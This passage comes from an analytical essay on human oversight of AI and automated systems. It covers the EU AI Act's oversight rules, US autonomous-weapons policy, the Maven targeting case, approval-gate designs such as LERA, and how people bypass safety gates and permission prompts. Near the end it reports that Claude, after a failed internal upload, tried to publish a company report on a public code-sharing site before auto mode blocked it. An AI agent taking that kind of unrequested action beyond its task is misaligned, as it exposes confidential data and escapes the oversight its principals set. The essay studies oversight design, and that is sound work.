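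- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

The overseer must be able to do all of these things, but none of them requires the system to wait before acting. A system that acts by default could therefore comply if a prepared person monitored it and could reverse its decisions.

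Chiodo and colleagues infer from the requirement for "effective" oversight that a person must be able to do more than accept or halt the output. Article 14 partly supports them, because it mentions overriding and reversing an output as well as stopping the system. But they also want "effective" to mean that the system must consult a person during its work, and nothing in the article requires that. Baum and Laux interpret the article as requiring a switch that someone is ready and able to use, and argue that this may protect people better than requiring someone to approve everything. That is plausible, but depends on how well people monitor systems in practice. Awareness of automation bias is also weak protection if, as the earlier review found, training and instructions don't prevent it.

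Article 14 doesn't apply yet. Under amendments that the European Union signed in July 2026, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, which include hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore start using a hiring system in November 2027 and never have to meet Article 14, as long as the system's design doesn't change significantly.

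An agent that pays a wholesaler's invoices probably isn't high-risk under the Act, and Article 22 protects individuals, not corporate suppliers. Neither rule would require holding the €18,400 payment for human review.

### Two people before anyone acts on a match

Article 14(5), by contrast, makes human judgment necessary for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a watch list. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification, or base a decision on it, until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The system can keep finding matches while confirmation is pending.

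Suppose the system scans 100,000 faces and wrongly matches one in 1,000, producing 100 false matches. If a single checker wrongly confirms 20 per cent of these, 20 innocent people are at risk of being stopped. Two checkers whose errors are independent would both wrongly confirm only four. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because both look at the same blurred picture, the number is about nine. The word "separately" therefore matters, but two people who separately check the same poor image may still make the same mistake.

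Under the exception, EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The rest of Article 14 still applies, and another provision of the Act prohibits decisions with adverse legal effects that rest solely on a match from recorded footage. But police and border agencies are obvious users of this technology, and a false match in their work can lead to arrest or deportation, so Article 14's strictest requirement may be missing where a mistake would do the most harm.

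### "Appropriate levels" of judgment over weapons

The AI Act doesn't cover military systems. The main U.S. policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced the directive of 2012. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". How much a person must decide depends on the type of weapon.

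| Type of weapon | What the operator does | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects individual targets or a specific group, such as a particular flight of aircraft | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Can stop attacks on targets that the weapon selects | Required, except for certain defensive uses against objects |
| Other autonomous | Activates the weapon, which then selects and attacks targets | Required, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |

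Where the directive requires a senior review, three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before operational use. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Once the weapon is in use, nobody has to judge each target. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. These approvals and limits are judgments made in advance about a kind of action, like an agent's permission rules.

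The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term". This flexibility is useful because a ship's crew might not have time to approve each shot at a salvo of missiles, but it also makes the standard hard to violate. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the new directive for repeating the 2012 phrase instead of clarifying it.

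The terms aren't settled either. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. Australia's coalition partners have three different policy formulations, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

No treaty specific to autonomous weapons is in force. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons without agreeing on a common rule. The convention's members decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. The UN Secretary-General had called for a binding treaty by 2026. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that on 4 September 2026, US and Russian opposition made it doubtful that countries meeting that day would agree on international rules.

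### Maven and the strikes on Iran

The US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026 raised the question of how much time people have to judge a target. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled military system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

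Much of what matters for human oversight has not been established. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web.

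The rate of strikes doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. Ten officers working in parallel would have had more than 14 minutes per target, and staff may have examined some targets weeks earlier. To judge the oversight, an investigator would need to know who approved the school as a target, what they saw, and whether they had time to question it.

Directive 3000.09 would not necessarily have required a senior review of such a system. It excludes systems that aren't weapons, and software that only proposes targets may fall under that exclusion. If an operator then selects the target, the weapon that strikes it can count as semi-autonomous and so need no senior review. The directive requires training and interfaces that operators can readily understand, but it sets no minimum time or information for selecting a target.

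### Tracking and tracing

Many participants in the debate over autonomous weapons have called for "meaningful human control". Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for such control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it and to the relevant facts around it, so its behaviour would change if those reasons or facts did. *Tracing* means that responsibility for what the system does leads back to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

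A commander might approve targets that software has selected, one every 86 seconds. No strike happens without her approval, so she passes the necessity test. But the software may list a building as a barracks when it has since become a school. If she has only an old image, she will approve the strike whether the building holds soldiers or children. Tracking fails because the most important fact, who is in the building, does not affect the outcome. A recent image and enough time to study it could restore tracking.

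It is less clear whether the strike meets the tracing condition. The commander knows that she will have to answer for the strike, but if she doesn't know how old the images are or how often the software is wrong, she lacks the understanding that tracing requires. A senior officer who knew both and still set the pace might have that understanding. Responsibility would then trace to that officer, although someone else approved the strike.

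These conditions don't always require a human to approve each action. A defensive gun that fires only at incoming rockets might satisfy both if its designers and crew understood it well. People who believe that a human should decide on every use of lethal force would therefore find the conditions too weak. The conditions are also hard to apply when the people involved disagree. If a commander wants speed and her legal adviser wants caution, the tracking condition alone doesn't determine whose reasons the system should follow.

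### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had limited control over what happened, which protects the technology's reputation. The title compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Chiodo and colleagues add that blaming the operator can keep a faulty system in use.

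Chiodo and colleagues apply the idea to the Uber crash in Tempe. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Chiodo and colleagues write that civil liability also fell on the operator, but Uber settled with the victim's relatives within weeks of the crash.

The Tempe crash is only a partial example of a moral crumple zone, because the operator had some control. Paying attention would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. But the late alert and the one-person crew were Uber's decisions. It was fair to blame her for watching a video, but unjust to treat that as the whole explanation.

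The commander with the outdated image is a clearer case. If an inquiry blamed her alone because she gave the approval, it would hold her responsible for missing a fact she had no way to discover. Her approval would also let whoever supplied the image and set the pace escape blame.

### Whether blame improves systems

The case for naming a responsible person is that it creates pressure for better systems. Someone who must answer for a system's mistakes has a reason to learn how it fails, demand better information and refuse to use it when it isn't safe. If nobody is responsible, the vendor can blame the user, the user can blame the software, and the fault may go unfixed.

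This argument applies to people who have the power to refuse. The officials who review autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 can withhold approval until the developer fixes a problem. An operator in a test car can complain or resign but can't redesign the alert.

Holding an operator liable for a fault they can't fix can weaken the company's incentive to fix it. Suppose a fault causes €3 million of harm a year and would cost €1 million a year to fix. A company that has to pay for all the harm saves €2 million a year by fixing it. If the courts assign 80 per cent of the liability to the operator, the company's share is only €600,000, which is less than the cost of the repair. The operator can't pay the rest, so the victims bear most of the loss.

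It therefore makes sense to name a responsible person, but only one who can change the system or stop its use. Chiodo and colleagues say the GDPR and the AI Act go some way towards this by imposing duties on the companies that design or use these systems. They would still hold an overseer liable for malice or serious negligence, but they think designers should have built in safeguards against both.

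### Explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it

Chiodo and colleagues also argue that involving people more deeply in a decision makes it easier to explain but harder to assign responsibility for, a trade-off they call unavoidable. When a loan officer only approves or rejects the machine's final answer, an investigator can easily identify her contribution but may not know how the machine reached that answer. If the machine instead asks her 20 questions along the way, the investigator can learn something about its process from each one. But the result then depends on a long chain of her answers and the machine's calculations, so it is hard to tell which of them caused a mistake.

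The argument is conceptual, and the effect was not measured in real systems. "Unavoidable" also seems too strong. In the paper's formalism, the machine follows fixed rules, so an investigator with a complete log could rerun it, changing one answer each time. For 20 yes-or-no questions, that takes 20 runs. But two answers may matter only in combination, and testing every combination would take more than a million runs. Changing an early answer may also lead the machine to ask questions that the officer never answered. Still, good records and repeat runs could make the trade-off less severe.

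An oversight arrangement that makes it easy to assign responsibility may also make it easy to assign it to the wrong person. When one person approves a loan with a click, the record shows who approved it, but not whether that person had the information needed to refuse it.

Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could learn from British asbestos law when nobody can identify the decisive step. Some workers developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos, and nobody could prove whose asbestos had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused, so an employer responsible for ten of a worker's 40 years of exposure might pay a quarter of the damages. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma the same year and let victims claim the full amount from any one responsible employer, which protects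 them when the others have gone out of business. Courts could estimate exposure to asbestos, but they have no comparable measure for dividing responsibility between a developer, an employer and a clerk. They could begin with what each had the power to change.

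## Designs that block action until judgment is given

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires the wholesaler to hold the €18,400 payment for human review, so if the company wants a hold, it has to build one itself. Liu proposes a general architecture for this, called LERA, which makes an action with irreversible effects impossible until a judgment permits it.

### LERA's two parts and two axioms

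LERA separates forming a judgment from enforcing it.

- LERA-J forms the judgment. It considers the situation and produces a signal about whether the action may go ahead, but it has no means of carrying anything out.
- LERA-G is the lock. Every route to execution runs through it, and it holds them all shut until it has verified a signal that only LERA-J can produce.

At the wholesaler, LERA-J could be the clerk and the evidence she consults. LERA-G could be a program on a separate computer that holds the only bank credentials and releases a payment only after receiving her signature. The agent could prepare transfers but couldn't send them.

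The first of Liu's two axioms is that execution depends on permission built into the system's structure, not on the system's capability, so even a more capable agent can't act without permission. The second is that execution must result from judgment, not merely come after it. If the clerk reviews the invoice at nine and refuses it, but a timer sends the money at ten anyway, the system violates the second axiom because the payment didn't depend on her judgment.

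Liu compares LERA to a circuit breaker, but it is more like a breaker that an electrician has switched off and locked before working on the wires. Household breakers are default-execute, because they normally stay closed, letting current flow, and open only when there is a fault.

LERA is only a concept so far. Liu, an independent researcher, proposed it in a single-author preprint in January 2026, without an implementation or a test. The preprint also leaves the engineering vague. Any software lock has to check whether a valid signal has arrived, which is an "if–else construct", though Liu insists that LERA-G is not one. The lock's effectiveness depends on whether the agent can reach, alter or bypass that check.

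### Similar gates for AI agents

*Faramesh* (2026) gives each action one of three answers: permit, defer or deny. Only "permit" lets the action run, while "defer" suspends it until something else happens, such as a person approving it. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) uses a similar set of answers and denies the action if the agent's credentials have expired or the rules are unavailable. No AI model takes part in the decision, so the same request under the same rules always gets the same answer.

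*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) adds a finite list of permitted action types. The agent can't write its own commands for sensitive tools. It can only request actions on the list, which are allowed or refused according to fixed rules. If the software is correct and every action passes through it, nothing the model writes can cause an action that the rules forbid. This guarantees that each action was authorised, but it doesn't make the model behave well, so an agent with permission to pay suppliers could still pay the wrong one.

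All three designs block actions by default, but rules that someone wrote earlier would let most actions through. The designs are therefore better evidence that blocking is feasible than that a person will have judged the actions that are allowed.

### Interlocks, second persons and coded locks

Older industries have used such locks for decades. The simplest is the machine interlock. eCFR's *Machinery and Machine Guarding*, part of the US federal regulations, defines a guard for power presses that normally prevents the press from starting unless the guard encloses the danger point. The block is physical, but it depends only on the guard's position, so nobody has to decide that the press should run. A two-hand control involves the operator more, because she must keep pressing with both hands while the press closes, but it establishes only that her hands are out of the way.

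The two-person rule for nuclear weapons requires a second person to be present and to use judgment. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), nobody may be alone in certain zones around a weapon. Both people must know the task well enough to detect an incorrect act promptly, and must act at once to stop it. Screening, training, entry controls and military discipline enforce the rule. The second person's presence is required for the work, but her judgment is closer to monitoring, because her colleague can take each step without her approval.

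Wiese explains in *The myth of the big red button* that a code must enable a land-based missile before a crew can launch it. The crew's two members must then turn a key and three switches at the same moment, which counts as one "launch vote", and a launch takes two votes from separate crews. The equipment enforces these steps, so one officer can't get around them by persuasion. Several crews can also override a crew that tries to prevent an authorised launch.

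The third precedent is the coded lock. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* defines a permissive action link as a device that prevents the arming or launching of a weapon until someone enters the right code. Another lock inside the weapon keeps electrical energy away from the firing system until the lock receives a unique pattern of pulses that indicates human intent. The weapon can't store this pattern, so a person has to enter it. A wrong pattern jams the lock in the safe position. A separate component fails early in a fire or crash, so a damaged weapon can't detonate.

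Military insiders summarise the aim as "always/never", meaning that the weapon must always work when the President orders it and never otherwise. In the notation of the three clerks, that is a *g* of 1 and a *b* of 0, with "good" meaning only "authorised". The locks establish that an order came from the right person but leave the President to judge whether it is wise, much as LERA-G would leave the merits of a payment to LERA-J.

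### Whether the gate could open without a person

Liu allows LERA-J to combine algorithms, fixed rules and human judgment, and lets each organisation choose who or what makes the final decision. A company could therefore connect an AI classifier to the gate and call the result LERA. The gate would satisfy both axioms on paper, but the €18,400 could still go out at three in the morning with only a machine's approval.

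Liu says elsewhere that LERA doesn't hand judgment over to the system's own logic, and that for now only people, or institutions that people govern, can bear responsibility for irreversible consequences. These statements count against this reading but don't rule it out, because a company can accept responsibility for a classifier that nobody supervises.

The nuclear lock suggests a firmer rule, under which algorithms may supply evidence but the system can neither store nor produce the signal that opens the gate. The wholesaler could keep the signing key on a device that only the clerk carries. LERA would need this rule as a third axiom if its purpose is to keep people in charge. Even then, the axiom would establish only that a person acted, not that she thought about the decision.

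### Authority without accuracy

LERA also does nothing to make the clerk's judgment correct. It makes sense to treat that as a separate problem, because even a correct refusal has no effect if the software ignores it. A company that builds a reliable gate first can improve her training and her screen later without changing the gate.

But this justifies the gate only as a first step. The testers who approved 86 per cent of dangerous commands had full authority to refuse them. So did Bybit's signers, who were led by a false display to authorise a theft. Until the second step follows, the gate slows the company down and gives it little protection, while customers and managers may believe that someone is checking.

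### Where one action ends and the next begins

Designers of an approval gate must decide what exactly a person will approve. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes how an agent's action takes shape in stages. The software interprets a request as a goal, turns the goal into a plan, translates the plan into tool calls, and fills in the exact details. An approval given at one stage may no longer apply at the next because the evidence has expired, the company has changed its policy, or the agent has altered the action.

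A workable solution to this part of the problem is to put the gate after the last change and make the approval valid only for that exact action. Liu's definition of execution supports this placement. It defines execution as committing an action to the physical or irreversible domain, which includes sending a transfer but not drafting one.

Combinations of actions are harder to classify than single ones. Deleting a file is reversible while a backup exists, and deleting an old backup is harmless while the file exists, but an agent that does both destroys the data permanently. An agent could also split one large payment into many, each too small to need approval. The designer can group actions by their combined effect, for instance by treating all payments to one payee in a week as a single payment, but has to think of each grouping in advance. No architecture can do this work, so whoever draws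 up the list of actions makes some of the most important judgments in a default-block system.

### When waiting does the harm

Automatic emergency braking saves lives because it brakes without waiting for the driver. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, projects that making it standard on new cars and light trucks will save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year.

Nuclear power stations work on the same principle. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems*, guidance from Britain's nuclear regulator, is meant to ensure that safety systems can keep a plant within its limits for about 30 minutes without relying on an operator to start or adjust them. Designers decide in advance what the plant should do in an emergency, so operators have time to understand what is happening before the plant relies on them.

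In such cases, the gate is easier to defend if it blocks only actions that move the system away from a safe state. Accepting delay, as Liu does, does not solve the problem. Starting a reactor, for example, should need permission, but shutting it down should not. The wholesaler's agent should wait for the clerk before sending money but be free to put a suspicious payment on hold by itself.

It isn't always obvious which state is safe. Uber suppressed its test car's emergency braking because false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres, and a supplier who goes unpaid for a month may stop delivering. Someone has to compare the harm of acting wrongly with the harm of waiting wrongly. The Air Force makes a narrow exception to its two-person rule for emergencies that immediately threaten people or the security of a weapon. Exercises don't count as emergencies, so staff can't use the exception to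 avoid routine inconvenience.

### Who can loosen the gate

Liu calls the gate impossible to bypass, but defines this as meaning that nobody can get past it without changing the system's architecture. Someone can always change the architecture, and that person usually works for an organisation that wants the work done faster.

For *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, the German accident insurers (DGUV) asked 839 people, mostly safety professionals, about the factory machines they knew. On average, they estimated that workers had bypassed the safeguards on 27 per cent of machines, and on 10 per cent permanently. They said this usually happened during fault-finding, set-up and repair, when a guard slows the job or makes it impossible. Half knew of a case in which a manager had been aware of the bypassing. The estimated share of machines with bypassed safeguards was 33 per cent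 where managers tolerated the practice and 23 per cent elsewhere.

The respondents weren't a random sample, and they were estimating. More than half also thought bypassing had become less common over the previous ten years. Still, the machines can crush a hand, and the people who remove the guards are often the ones at risk, whereas an office worker who turns off a payment check has less to fear.

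Approval prompts are even easier to switch off in AI agents. Anthropic describes a single setting in Claude Code that turns off every permission prompt. The company later reported that 62 per cent of users had either used this setting or turned off further prompts for shell commands.

Even nuclear launch controls may have been subject to the same pressure. Blair (2015), a former missile launch officer, writes that until 1977 the panel that unlocked Minuteman missiles had to be set to eight zeroes, and that every crew knew this. The Air Force told Congress that no such code had ever enabled or launched a Minuteman, but Blair quotes a 1973 manual that gives eight zeroes as the normal setting, and says that crews kept that setting during the launch procedure too. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objects that an earlier note by Blair confused permissive action links with other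 use control systems, so the dispute concerns launch controls rather than those links.

According to Blair, the Air Force then wanted to save money by having fewer missile crew members, which meant that each would be on duty more often. To give them some relief, it let one officer sleep during a shift, which weakened the two-person rule. To compensate, it removed the unlocking code from the launch centre, so crews had to receive the code with the launch order. This new safeguard was stronger than the two-person rule, and it was added because somebody asked what that rule had been protecting against.

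To keep a gate from being loosened, the person who can change it should not be the one who benefits from speed, and exceptions should expire automatically. In *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), an agent's request becomes a draft unless someone has enabled automatic execution for particular tools and a limited time. When the time is up, requests become drafts again without anyone having to restore the setting. The German respondents' most popular remedy was a smarter safeguard, such as a camera that can tell a person from a machine part. They also reported much less tampering with devices such as light barriers than with movable guards, which DGUV attributes to light barriers getting in the way less. Likewise, people have less reason to remove a gate that stops only a few important actions.

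### A rule for where a gate pays

These objections suggest using gates selectively, and simple arithmetic can help to choose where. A gate is worth its cost if

*p* × *H* × *d* > *R* + *D* + *W*.

On the left, *p* is the probability that the action is bad, *H* is the harm it would do, and *d* is the share of bad actions that the reviewer stops (1 − *b* in the clerks' notation). The right side contains the costs per action of the review (*R*), the delay (*D*) and wrongful refusals (*W*). If refusing a good action loses *V*, then *W* is (1 − *p*) × (1 − *g*) × *V*.

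If an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $100,000 loss, its expected loss is $100. A reviewer who stops 13.6 per cent of bad actions, as Anthropic's testers did, saves an average of $13.60 per action. Auto mode, which stopped 89 per cent, would save $89. If review, delay and wrongful refusals together cost $20 per action, a gate must stop 20 per cent of bad actions to break even, so the human reviewer loses $6.40 per action and auto mode gains $69.

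Human approval is worth less when another safeguard is already in place. In Anthropic's study, the testers stopped only six of the 1,053 dangerous commands that auto mode would have let through. Adding them as a second gate would have been worth about 57 cents per action in this example, enough to pay for 57 seconds of work at $36 an hour, with nothing left to cover the delay. A second reviewer is worth more if she can find out something the first can't, for instance by phoning a supplier.

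The inputs are uncertain, especially *p*. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, the two gates save $1.36 and $8.90, and neither saving covers a cost of $20. If a $100,000 loss would bankrupt a firm, the firm should count the harm as more than $100,000. The detection rate can also change, because each extra gate takes attention away from the others.

Liu would probably object to using the formula at all, since in LERA efficiency matters only once an action is legitimate. For some decisions that is right. A person facing a missile strike or the loss of a disability benefit may be owed a human decision even if a machine makes fewer mistakes, and the formula doesn't account for that. The formula suits a company deciding how to protect its own money and files.

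### Sorting the wholesaler's actions

Anthropic graded harm in its users' sessions on a scale from 0, for overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for leaking a company's entire source code. The scale combines reversibility with stakes. It helps to consider the two separately when designing gates, because a company can often change one without changing the other.

Suppose an agent that removes duplicate files deletes the wrong file once in 500 deletions, and a one-minute human check before each deletion would catch half of these errors. At €36 an hour, each check costs 60 cents. If the file is gone for good and replacing it costs €5,000, the check saves an average of €5 per deletion. If restoring the file from a backup costs €20, the check saves only two cents, so a reliable backup removes the need for it.

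Filing invoices doesn't need prior approval either. If the agent misfiles one invoice in 100 and each mistake costs €10 to correct, a perfect reviewer saves an average of 10 cents per invoice, but a 30-second check costs 30 cents.

Suppose one in 200 payments to new accounts is fraudulent and a phone call catches 90 per cent of frauds. Calling to check the €18,400 payment then saves about €83 on average. Ten minutes of the clerk's time costs €6, and delay and wrongful refusals might add another €6. At a total cost of €12, the call would break even if about one such payment in 1,400 were fraudulent.

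| Action | Can the company undo it? | Stakes | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing an invoice | Yes | Low | No gate, with a monthly sample |
| Deleting a duplicate file | Yes, from a backup | Low | No gate while the backup lasts |
| Putting a suspicious payment on hold | Yes | Usually low | The agent acts at once and tells the clerk |
| Paying a regular supplier's known account | Rarely | Moderate | Limits per payment and per week, and an AI reviewer |
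| Paying a new account | Rarely | High | The payment waits until the clerk has phoned |
| Sending company files to an outsider | No | High | The files wait until the clerk has seen them and the recipient |
| Changing the list of supplier accounts | Yes | High | The change waits until the clerk has phoned |
| Deleting backups | No | Very high | Never |

An agent may take a dangerous action while doing a harmless task. At Anthropic, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt. A gate on the task "share the report" would not have stopped this, because the danger arose only when Claude changed the destination.

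The list of supplier accounts is the easiest row to get wrong. Editing it moves no money, and anyone can reverse the edit in seconds, so a rule based only on reversibility would let the agent make the edit without approval. But an agent that can add the new account to the list can make the €18,400 a routine payment, so no approval request reaches the clerk's phone.
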